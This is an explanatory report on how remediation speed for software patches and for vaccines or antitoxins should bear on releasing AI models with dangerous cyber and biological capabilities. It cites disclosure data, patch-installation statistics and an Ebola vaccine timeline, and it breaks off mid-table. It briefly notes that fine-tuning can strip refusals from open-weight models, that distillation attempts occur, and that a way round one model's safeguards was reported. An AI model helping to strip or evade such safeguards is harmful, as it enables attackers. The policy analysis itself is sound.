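# Remediation speed and the release of AI models with dangerous capabilities

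## What remediation speed is and why it bears on releasing a model

Remediation speed is the pace at which people can undo or block a harm once they know about it. It varies widely between fields. Software companies often repair a flaw within weeks, while a vaccine against a new virus can take years, and for some viruses nobody has made one. The difference matters to developers of artificial intelligence (AI) because their strongest models can now help attackers in several fields at once, including software break-ins, pathogens and poisons. Before releasing such a model, a developer has to judge how much damage it could help someone do. How long the damage would last is a separate question. Suppose two capabilities are equally dangerous on the day of release, but the harm from one takes weeks to fix and the harm from the other takes years. Should the developer release the first more readily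 than the second?

Slow remediation makes releasing a model riskier, because a harm goes on doing damage until someone can stop it. It also makes a short delay less useful. Holding a model back for three months helps a good deal if a patch will be ready in two. If the only fix is a vaccine ten years away, a three-month delay achieves almost nothing, and the developer has to choose between relying on safeguards that must hold for a decade and not releasing the model at all. Any rule that ties release to remediation has to account for both effects.

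### The basic terms

*Remediation* means removing a weakness or countering a harm, for example by patching software, providing a vaccine, drug or antidote, or closing a supply route. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of Mozilla, which used Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the model's public release.

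*Remediation time* runs from the moment a threat becomes known until a fix protects a stated share of those exposed. If a browser maker learns of a flaw on 1 March and it takes until 1 April for 90% of users to be running the repaired version, the remediation time at 90% is a month. The share has to be stated because a fix protects only the people or systems it reaches. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of releasing AI models for download, makes the same point about patches written by AI. An AI model may speed up the writing, but the patch helps only once somebody has validated it and rolled it out, and users have adopted it. The *unremediated tail* is the share of systems or people that a fix reaches very late or never, such as a hospital scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues updates.

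The *exposure window* is the period in which attackers can cause a harm and the fix is not yet widely in place. If criminals start using a flaw on a Monday and most users have patched by Friday of the following week, the window is eleven days. The window can open before the remediation clock starts if attackers find the flaw before defenders do.

Landolt and colleagues give a simple formula for the damage done during the window. In each period, a working attack does damage *d* × (1 − *c*), where *d* is the damage to a fully exposed population and *c* is the share that the fix already covers. Coverage stays at zero until the fix ships and then grows at a steady adoption rate. In an invented example, one fix ships after 4 weeks and reaches another 10% of those exposed each week, while a second ships after 52 weeks and reaches another 2% each week. If both capabilities are equally dangerous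 at the start, with the same *d*, and an attacker strikes every week, the total harm is about 9 weeks' worth of full damage in the first case and about 77 in the second. The formula is optimistic in assuming that coverage eventually reaches everyone. It also holds *d* constant, which doesn't fit an epidemic that grows or a poison that acts within minutes.

*Uplift* is how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success over what other tools already allow. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a Mythos model needed 31 minutes in Anthropic's tests to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. The uplift is large for an attacker who could never have written that exploit without the model, and small for one who could have written it with an older model. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which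 a developer has said it will add safeguards or withhold a model. A developer might set one at the point where a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have such thresholds in their written safety policies.

### Fixing the world and fixing the model

A developer who discovers that a released model is helping attackers can train it to refuse more requests, put filters in front of it or withdraw access. Other people can reduce the harm that the same help does, by patching software or vaccinating the population. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls the first kind of response capability-modifying interventions and the second adaptation, which it divides by the point at which it acts. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder even though the capability has spread, defence blocks or softens the first harm, and remedy limits the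 damage that follows. For an engineered pathogen, avoidance might be screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA, defence might be a vaccine, and remedy might be hospital treatment.

The two kinds of repair take very different amounts of time. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, apparently because officials had learned of a way round the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, and the company moved that day to switch the model off for every customer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. The Washington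 Examiner reported that Anthropic had added more safeguards before the controls were lifted. Withdrawal took hours, and the whole episode lasted nineteen days. The episode is weaker evidence about repair than about withdrawal, because Anthropic disputed that there was much to repair. It said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find.

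Fixing the model has limits, however quickly it is done. It does not take back an exploit or a recipe that someone already has. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* lists other limits: such measures can fail, they block good uses along with bad ones, and they become less feasible as ever smaller groups learn to train capable models. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) is more favourable to restriction. It holds that some cases warrant limits on what AI can do and who may use it, and toxin design is one of the three cases it examines. The positions are compatible because restricting a model gives people time, and how useful that time is depends on whether they can use it to make the world less vulnerable.

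### Forms of release, from most to least reversible

"Release" can mean many kinds of access to a model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar scale, which separates access that only lets people query a model from access that also lets them retrain it through the developer's service. For remediation, four forms of release are enough, distinguished by how much a developer can still take back.

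The most reversible form of deployment is internal use, where only the developer's own staff and systems run the model. Internal use still carries risks, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers it in a separate section. Release to selected partners is the next most reversible, because the developer knows who the partners are and can end access for each one individually. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers the same underlying model under another name, Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. According to Axios, OpenAI also gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners.

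The third form is hosted public access with safeguards. Anyone may use the model, but it runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and every request passes through them. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cyberattacks or about biology and chemistry, and pass them to an older, weaker model. The developer can tighten a classifier overnight or close an account. Toby Shevlane, a governance researcher, named the general idea structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as offering capabilities through a controlled interface so that the developer can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. Anthropic has kept to this pattern. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, Fable goes to everyone with safeguards and Mythos to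 organisations that apply through verification programmes.

The last form of release is open weights. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Once the weights are published, anyone can download a copy and use it without sending requests through the developer. The file does not include filters that ran on the developer's servers, and users can remove the refusals trained into the weights by training the model further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that one person who does so can pass the altered copy on to many others. The developer cannot see who has the model or delete their copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore calls open-weight releases irreversible and treats publishing the weights as the critical boundary on the spectrum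 of release forms.

A hosted model's capabilities can still leak through distillation, in which a competitor collects the model's answers in bulk and trains a new model on them. Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts, and Fable 5 has a classifier for them. But distillation takes more effort than downloading a model, and it produces only an approximation of the original.

Remediation speed matters more when a model's weights are public. While a model is hosted, its developer can modify it as others develop defenses such as software patches and vaccines. Once the weights are public, remediation depends entirely on those defenses and how quickly they arrive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open models only several months behind the best closed ones, which is a long time for producing a software patch but a short time for developing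 a new vaccine.

### Where the argument came from

AI developers took their first ideas about release from computer security, where the usual practice is *coordinated disclosure*, also called responsible disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software maker privately and publishes after a set period. In the standard economic model, which Landolt and colleagues trace to Arora and co-authors, the best deadline is long enough for the maker to write a patch but short enough to make the maker hurry. The industry settled on 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension. Publication does some harm by telling attackers about the flaw, but it leads to a fix that outlasts the harm.

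In February 2019 OpenAI declined to publish the full weights of GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from information security. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how OpenAI's critics drew on the same field. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, appealed to it when he justified publishing his own team's model in full. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a generator of fake news, on the reasoning that defenders need to study the attack. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students who replicated GPT-2, objected that OpenAI's delay of several months was excessive because software researchers often delay publication by only about a month. The analogy with software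 is flawed because a month's delay is reasonable if a patch takes about a month, and nobody had a patch for fake text.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask what determines, in any field, whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. For attackers, they name two factors. The first is counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or sharing it among themselves. The second is whether they can absorb and apply it. The people who gain most from publication are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Different parts of a publication reach different people, and trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model themselves. Researchers often add that a rival will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe leave that excuse out of the calculation and suggest asking which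 decision one would want the whole field to make.

Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. Their benefit also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. A solution may not exist because the weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system", or because the attack overwhelms any defence. Spreading a solution is easy when one company can change one website, but hard when millions of people must each do something. These last two factors describe remediation speed, though Shevlane and Dafoe don't use the term, and the only timescale they give is that software patches often take a matter of weeks.

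Software meets nearly all of these conditions. Patches are often easy to write, they spread by automatic update, and flaws are common enough that attackers would probably find them even if nobody published them. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with fields where one or more of those conditions fail. Publishing how to make a virus gives defenders little help if nobody can make a vaccine, as with HIV. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the locks by hand, building by building. A centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium but does not help its neighbour build a better bunker. For AI, Shevlane and Dafoe worried most about social weaknesses, such as the habit of trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which criminals had already exploited by faking a chief executive's voice. People cannot patch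 that habit as they would patch code, and they would not entirely want to lose it.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security. Their framework doesn't assign weights to its factors, so two careful people could apply it and reach different conclusions. It also deliberately leaves out the other benefits of open science. The framework doesn't classify cases by subject. They allow that publication could be justified for a disease if researchers could develop an effective treatment in reasonable time. By the same logic, a software flaw that nobody can patch should be treated like the master keys.

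Their picture of software has held up less well than the rest. They assumed that patches "fully resolve the vulnerability". In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI models repair flaws in private test systems. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of the 524 checks made after a repair had stopped the first one. The checks were not independent of one another, so this 18% is not a general failure rate, but it does show that a patch can leave a system exploitable. Landolt and colleagues say coordinated disclosure depends on attackers not already knowing the flaw, on the maker patching it before anyone else rediscovers it, and on attackers needing a long time to work backwards from a published patch to the flaw. They find that AI is eroding all three conditions. Working backwards from a patch used to take days or weeks and now takes hours, so releasing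 a patch can put everyone who has not yet installed it in more danger than before.

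## Software: how a flaw is patched and how long it takes

Software patches are often quick to write and cost almost nothing to copy, so repair should be faster in software than in any other field. The delays come before the patch is written, while news of the flaw travels from its finder to the people who maintain the code, and afterwards, while the fix reaches everyone who runs it.

Anthropic runs a programme that gives selected defenders its unreleased Mythos Preview model. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's 22 May update on the programme, describes a flaw that the model found in wolfSSL, an open-source library that secures connections on billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and so made a fake bank site look genuine to visitors. The library's maintainers have since patched the flaw.

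### From suspected flaw to installed patch

Progress in fixing software used to be limited by how quickly people could find flaws. Anthropic thinks it is now limited by how quickly people can verify, report and patch the flaws its models find. A model's raw finding is either a crash or a guess that some code is unsafe. Someone has to reproduce the problem, decide whether it is a real weakness, rate its severity and check that nobody has already fixed it. Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms for this work. If nobody does it before a flaw is reported, whoever receives the report has to. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, writes that of five flaws Mythos reported in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, three were false alarms, one was a bug with no security consequence, and one was a real vulnerability.

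The finder then writes privately to whoever maintains the code, which means the vendor's engineers for a commercial product and usually volunteers for open-source software. The usual 90-day deadline for publication applies, but if a patch comes out sooner, the finder publishes about 45 days after the patch to give users time to install it first.

Maintainers have to write the fix, test that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else, and release a new version. Many were already struggling with a large number of poor AI-written bug reports when Anthropic's reports arrived. Some asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Maintainers also decide whether to publish a security advisory. If they release a fix without one, users have less reason to prioritize that update.

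The last step is installing the patch, which is done by people other than its developers. A browser can update itself overnight. A company that runs hundreds of business programs will usually test an update first, since a bad one can stop the business, and then wait for approval and a quiet hour to restart its servers. A library such as wolfSSL adds another step. Most people who depend on it have never heard of it, and they get the fix only when the makers of their devices and programs build in the new version.

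### How many reported flaws get a patch

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that follows the flaws its models find in open-source software as far as the release of a patch. On 2 November 2026 it gave these counts for the previous twelve months:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that an outside firm reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that a firm confirmed as real | 6,009 |
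| Findings that maintainers received | 5,087 |
| Findings that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Findings that maintainers patched | 629 |

Reports reach maintainers by two routes, so the table isn't quite a funnel. Outside firms had checked 1,862 of the 5,087 reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, without that check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for raw findings. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but fewer than a third of these had gone to maintainers by the checked route. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known. Anthropic says that many others are real and are waiting because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them. The firms had also looked at only one in six candidates. A shortage of people limits both checking and reporting, so a model that is better at finding bugs makes the queues longer.

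By November, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported, or about 12%. Anthropic's May figure covered only flaws rated high or critical, and maintainers had patched 75 of those 530, or 14%. The two shares are not strictly comparable, since the November count covers every level of severity, but there is no sign that maintainers were catching up. They wrote many more patches over the summer and autumn, but Anthropic also sent many more reports.

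The May update also put the average time to patch a serious bug found by Mythos at two weeks. This figure and the 12% share can both be true, because a plain average of patch times includes only flaws that have a patch. Suppose a hundred reports go out on one day, and maintainers fix twelve of them in two weeks and never touch the other 88. The average time to patch is two weeks and the patched share is 12%, and both figures are still the same a year later. A developer who took the average as the remediation time for open-source software would badly underestimate how long remediation takes.

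Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count in May. Most reports were still inside the 90-day window, some fixes had gone out without an advisory and the company had probably missed them, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason can no longer account for most of the gap. By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had sent at least 1,484 reports, of which 1,129 were unchecked and 355 were serious and had been checked. By 2 November all of these were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for these reports, maintainers would have patched only 42% of them, and some of the patches must be for later reports. The 42% figure is rough, because unchecked reports include false alarms that need no patch and Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals.

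Outsiders have had trouble checking the counts. Garrity, who works for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger of individual findings about five months after the project began in April. The dashboard gave 421 findings as patched, while the ledger showed 202 as fixed. The separate lists of public identifiers did not match the main ledger either. One had 70 entries where the ledger had 82, and another had 49 where the ledger had 77. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and had not reviewed it enough. Part of the mismatch may arise because Anthropic withholds a finding's details until its disclosure window closes. But Anthropic has also had to correct its counts. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the November totals were lower than October's, mainly because many reported findings had turned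 out to be duplicates. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in finding fault with other people's. Its criticism gives no reason to think the patched share is higher, however, since the ledger gives an even lower one, with 202 findings fixed and 2,096 reported but not confirmed as fixed.

Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more useful for judging the danger. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A volunteer who leaves a report unanswered may have read it and correctly decided that other work comes first. The unpatched 88% is therefore a poor measure of how much harm attackers could do.

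### How long installation takes

"Patched" on the dashboard means a fix exists. Anthropic warns that the fix may not be widely installed, and nobody publishes a single figure for the time from discovery to installation by the last user. Several companies measure the installation stage separately, mostly for flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps this list of flaws that attackers have already used, so organisations have most reason to fix these flaws.

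CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* summarises Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, which studied more than 13,000 organisations in 2025. The median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws, down from 38%. The median organisation also had more catalogued flaws to fix, 16 in 2025 compared with 11 in 2024. Since only about a quarter of flaws were fully fixed, the 43-day median presumably leaves out most of those still open and so understates how long patching takes, as Anthropic's two-week figure does.

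The credit-rating company Moody's reported longer times in October 2026, using data from the security-ratings firm Bitsight. The median time to patch was 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to have used and 107 days for the rest (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Evidence of attacks seems to speed up patching by only about three weeks.

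The security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion anonymised records, got a much shorter median. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) puts the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it at nine days, the same as the year before.

The medians of nine, 43 and 87 days differ largely because the three companies time different things. Moody's measures from a flaw's public disclosure, which includes the time an organisation takes to notice that it is affected, while Qualys measures from detection. Qualys also counts each affected machine separately, whereas Verizon measures the time taken to patch a flaw fully. If a firm has a flaw on a thousand machines, and automatic updates fix 900 in the first week but staff need five more weeks to fix the rest, the median per machine is under a week even though the firm takes six weeks to finish. The samples also differ,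 and companies that pay for vulnerability scanning probably patch faster than those that don't.

A curve showing how many systems remain exposed over time is more useful than a single median for judging how long a harm would last. Qualys drew such a curve from the share of instances still open each week after CISA added a flaw to the catalogue. In 2025, 35% were open after four weeks, up from 27% in 2024. Remediation levelled off at around 91%, leaving an unremediated tail of about 9% with no near-term prospect of closure. It had not reached 95%, so the data don't show how long that level of protection takes.

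The tail was about 47 million instances. The organisations in the sample closed more instances than in any earlier year, but they had far more to close. The total linked to the catalogue rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, and the number still open after four weeks rose from 31 million to 184 million. Verizon suggested that the data might show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on what any process can achieve while people must review, schedule and approve each change. Qualys uses the idea to argue for automated repair, which it sells. Four years of data can't establish a permanent limit, but they show that better tools and stricter mandates had not changed the remediation curve much.

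These installation figures predate the surge in flaws found by AI. Verizon's data end in October 2025, and Moody's used a February 2026 snapshot of flaws disclosed over the previous two years. Mythos Preview did not arrive until April 2026. Moody's warned that remediation times may have changed since its snapshot, and nobody has yet published comparable measurements for the second half of 2026.

### How soon attacks begin

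The exposure window also depends on how soon attackers exploit a flaw. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures time to exploit, the time from a patch's release to the first known attack. *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (Help Net Security) gives an average of 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates a mean of minus seven days for 2025, which means the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

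The mean can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers used one flaw 30 days before its patch and two others four and five days after theirs, the mean is minus seven days. The figure also covers only flaws that somebody attacked. It shows that zero-days, meaning flaws that attackers use before a fix is available, have become common among those flaws. The three flaws that Mandiant's investigators met most often in 2025 were all zero-days. Patching can still help after a zero-day attack. At least two groups broke into Microsoft SharePoint servers through one of those three flaws before Microsoft released its patch in July 2025, and three more groups did so afterwards, which prompt installation could have prevented.

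Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers part of the AI-era surge in disclosures, examining flaws disclosed and attacked from January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) summarizes its findings. Monthly disclosures more than doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google's researchers saw attackers use 141 flaws in those eight months, more than the 127 in all of 2025 but only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Most unpatched flaws do no harm because nobody attacks them, so defenders would have a manageable job if they could tell in advance which ones attackers would use.

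Google's researchers attribute most of the growth to *n-days*, flaws that attackers use after the details or the patch are public. The published averages support this. Zero-day attacks rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. If the totals include these, that leaves about 31 n-days for all of 2025 and about 53 for the first eight months of 2026. N-day attacks, the kind that installing patches quickly prevents, would then have risen from fewer than three a month to more than six.

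AI may help attackers most by speeding up the work of finding a flaw from its published patch. Google's researchers say only that it is "possible" that attackers now find it easier to turn patches and public announcements into attacks with AI than to discover new flaws. There is firmer evidence that attackers are fast than that AI is the reason. A security researcher quoted in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* watched an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public, sooner than most organisations could meet to approve the patch. The attacker then used the exploit against government customers.

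AI can also help attackers indirectly, by finding flaws that people then disclose in the normal way. An AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more were within seven. In the Qualys data, by comparison, half of the closed instances took more than nine days to close after the organisation had detected the flaw. Markovic adds that half of the flaws that AI probably found would let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine remotely, compared with 26% of those found by other means. Google's researchers attribute this mainly to defenders setting AI to search the most sensitive code first.

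The best organisations patch before there is any sign of attack. Abbasi counted 63.7 million instances that defenders closed in 2025 before the flaw entered CISA's catalogue, 30% more than in 2024. But the total number of instances grew faster, so the share closed ahead of time fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

### Whether AI speeds up repair as well

If AI sped up repair as much as it speeds up discovery, the exposure window might stay the same or shrink. The US defence research agency DARPA tested part of this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. Such contests show that a machine can write a working patch, but they provide less evidence about whether a maintainer would accept it or a hospital would install it.

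The clearest gains so far come from firms repairing their own code. Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's programs and proposes fixes, and in three weeks customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source maintainers had by then patched 75 of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The comparison is loose because Anthropic did not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were, but its explanation of the difference is convincing. A firm fixing its own code doesn't need a private report or have to negotiate with an overworked volunteer. Mozilla had the same advantage when it repaired the flaws Mythos had found in Firefox, and Firefox updates automatically.

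AI has done much less for the steps after the patch exists. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws that Mythos had exposed, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). Software vendors were sending out fixes in unprecedented numbers. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) notes that Microsoft repaired 622 flaws in its monthly release for July, and that the year's count of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit, told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can use the known flaws in the meantime.

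Outages over six days in mid-November 2026 suggested the damage that untested patches might do. They hit Microsoft's email service, US air traffic, several large banks, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). Officials said none was an attack. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched patches had played a part in the NSA and bank failures, and many commentators concluded that rushed patches were bringing down the systems they were meant to protect.

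The evidence for this is strong in one case and thin in most of the others. In *Incidents in the news*, Hochstein (2026) found explicit reports of security patching for only one of nine outages that week, the NSA's. The air-traffic failure followed work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable at a site in Arkansas. The personnel-software company Workday had trouble when services at its backup site wrote to live databases. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes its outage to a hidden defect in Windows, exposed when planned maintenance had reduced capacity just as traffic peaked. Apple mentioned an internal update without saying what it contained.

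The cause of the banks' outages is less clear. JPMorgan Chase blamed a "software bug" for the delays of 16 November. About a week later, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, attributed recent glitches to security patching in real time (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan is in a position to know, but he also has reason to prefer that explanation to carelessness. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything" (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). The head of research at Downdetector, a site that collects reports of outages, saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend (Gioino, 2026, *'The whole internet screams at once'*). The week's outages are better evidence that large systems break when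 people change them than that AI caused a wave of failures.

The NSA case deserves more weight because the agency faced risks both in waiting to patch and in patching. In October, researchers disclosed serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large part of the web. *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare recorded millions of attempts to exploit them while organisations were still installing the fixes. The following month, the NSA's patching disrupted its internal classified network for three days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in a television interview that some systems did "not come back up when you patch them as expected" (quoted in Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). *NSA continues response to interruptions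 in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that on the second day of the disruption, it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw that prompted the patching.

Failures like this limit how fast organisations can install patches. An organisation can shorten its tests, but each update is then more likely to stop something important from working, and after one bad failure its managers may well lengthen the tests again. AI could loosen this limit if it learned to predict what a patch will break. Amit Shah of the software company InstaLILY AI told Forlini that, at present, a model may find a flaw in seconds without information about what else depends on the code, and that the person who approves the fix sees a recommendation but not the systems the fix would affect.

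Opinions differ on how long the strain will last. Steinhauer expects discoveries to peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying problems in their software. Experts consulted by Axios in July were less hopeful, and expected attackers to benefit from automation two to three years before defenders do. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux operating system, saw signs in early November that the number of AI-prompted patches had already peaked. He was talking about patches entering the process, and the people who install them would notice a decline only after working through their backlog. By Qualys's figures, that backlog included 47 million openings that nobody had a plan to close, and it had built up before Mythos existed.

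## Biology: how vaccines, drugs and antitoxins are developed and how long it takes

A software company can release a patch the day its engineers finish it and replace it if it is faulty, but a vaccine can't be removed from someone who has already received it. Regulators want evidence that a vaccine or drug is safe and works before millions of people take it, and gathering that evidence usually takes far longer than designing the product. Delivery is also slow, because somebody has to manufacture each dose, ship it, often keep it cold, and persuade a person to take it.

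Vaccines prepare the immune system before a person is infected, and drugs treat people who already have an infection. An antitoxin consists of antibodies that bind a poison made by bacteria, such as those that cause anthrax and botulism. It neutralises poison still in the blood but can't undo damage already done, so patients need it early.

### The steps from first case to last dose

The response to the Ebola outbreak that the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared on 15 May 2026 illustrates how the steps fit together. The cause is Bundibugyo virus, which scientists identified in 2007. It had no vaccine, although a licensed one, Ervebo, protects against the related Zaire virus, which caused the West African epidemic of 2014–16. By 29 November the DRC had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases, including 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus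 enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

A response can't begin until someone detects the disease. The test that front-line health workers used most in this outbreak detects Zaire virus but not Bundibugyo. This substantially delayed the confirmation and isolation of cases, according to *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026) by the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), a temporary body that tracks how quickly the world can produce tests, treatments and vaccines. The epidemic may have begun months before the declaration (allAfrica, *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months*, 2026). Tests for Bundibugyo did exist, and Nuzzo (2026), in *Known pathogen, unprepared system*, attributes the delay to gaps in the system that should have used them. Nuzzo recommends tests that cover whole families of viruses. Health services can install such tests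 before an attack. A deliberate release can also go unnoticed. The first anthrax letters of 2001 were postmarked 18 September, and doctors confirmed the first case on 4 October.

Once a laboratory has a sample, it can sequence the agent's genome and share the result as a computer file. Vaccine designers can often start from the file alone, but checking a test or a vaccine against the real agent takes physical samples, which are much harder to get. IPPS's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) notes that more than 90% of those consulted in a 2025 assessment of diagnostics called access to samples a critical constraint.

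Developers save time at the design stage by using a platform, a standard vaccine into which they insert instructions for a protein from the new virus. Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026) describes two vaccines made this way. The University of Oxford's carries the instructions in a harmless, modified chimpanzee virus, and Moderna's carries them as messenger RNA (mRNA) inside tiny particles of fat. Researchers can build and test a platform years before an attack, then add the instructions once they have the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, issued its first Bundibugyo contracts within two weeks. The Serum Institute of India then took 14 days to make enough vaccine substance for the first trials, according to Lurie and Kelland's *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented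 speed is still not enough* (2026).

Animal studies come next, followed by a Phase 1 trial, which looks for side effects and an immune response in a small number of healthy people. Gavi's *The world’s first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials* (2026) describes Oxford's trial, which planned to enrol 50 adults. The first volunteers received a dose 80 days after the first report of a Bundibugyo case. In the West African Ebola outbreak, the interval was more than twice as long, even though developers had already begun work on a vaccine.

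Showing that a vaccine prevents disease is much harder. The main trial in the DRC, called Tumaini, uses ring vaccination, in which researchers offer a vaccine to contacts of a confirmed patient and then see who falls ill. Researchers gave the first dose on 26 October, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). That dose was Ervebo, which they are testing in case it also gives some protection against Bundibugyo. Oxford's vaccine joined the trial on 30 November, 199 days after the declaration (CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026)) and about four months after its first use in healthy volunteers.

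This step can't start before an outbreak, because the trial needs people who are at risk of catching the disease, and it may not finish if the outbreak ends too soon. Natural anthrax cases are too rare for such a trial, smallpox no longer occurs naturally, and infecting volunteers with either would be unethical. For these diseases, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can use its Animal Rule to approve a product on evidence that it works in animals and is safe in people. Developers can complete that process before an attack, but the evidence is weaker. The FDA approved tecovirimat as a smallpox drug this way in 2018. Researchers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo later tested it in people with mpox, a related disease, and reported in 2024 that it healed sores no faster than a placebo. It may still work against smallpox, but the mpox result is a reason for doubt.

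Regulators can review a platform's safety record and production methods in advance, but they usually make the final decision only after the trial. Manufacturers can start making doses before then. By July the Serum Institute had made about 620,000 doses of Oxford's vaccine, while the first safety trial was still recruiting. Those doses are worthless if the vaccine fails, but if it works, people can have them months sooner.

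Governments can also prepare for distribution by building cold stores and training vaccinators. People's willingness to take a new vaccine depends partly on trust that officials earned before the emergency. In August, Lurie and Kelland, who work for CEPI, judged disease surveillance and contact tracing in the DRC too weak to support an effective rollout.

### How long past countermeasures took

The following table counts days from the event in the third column. These starting points differ, so the counts are only roughly comparable.

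| Countermeasure | What existed beforehand | Day 0 | First authorisation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
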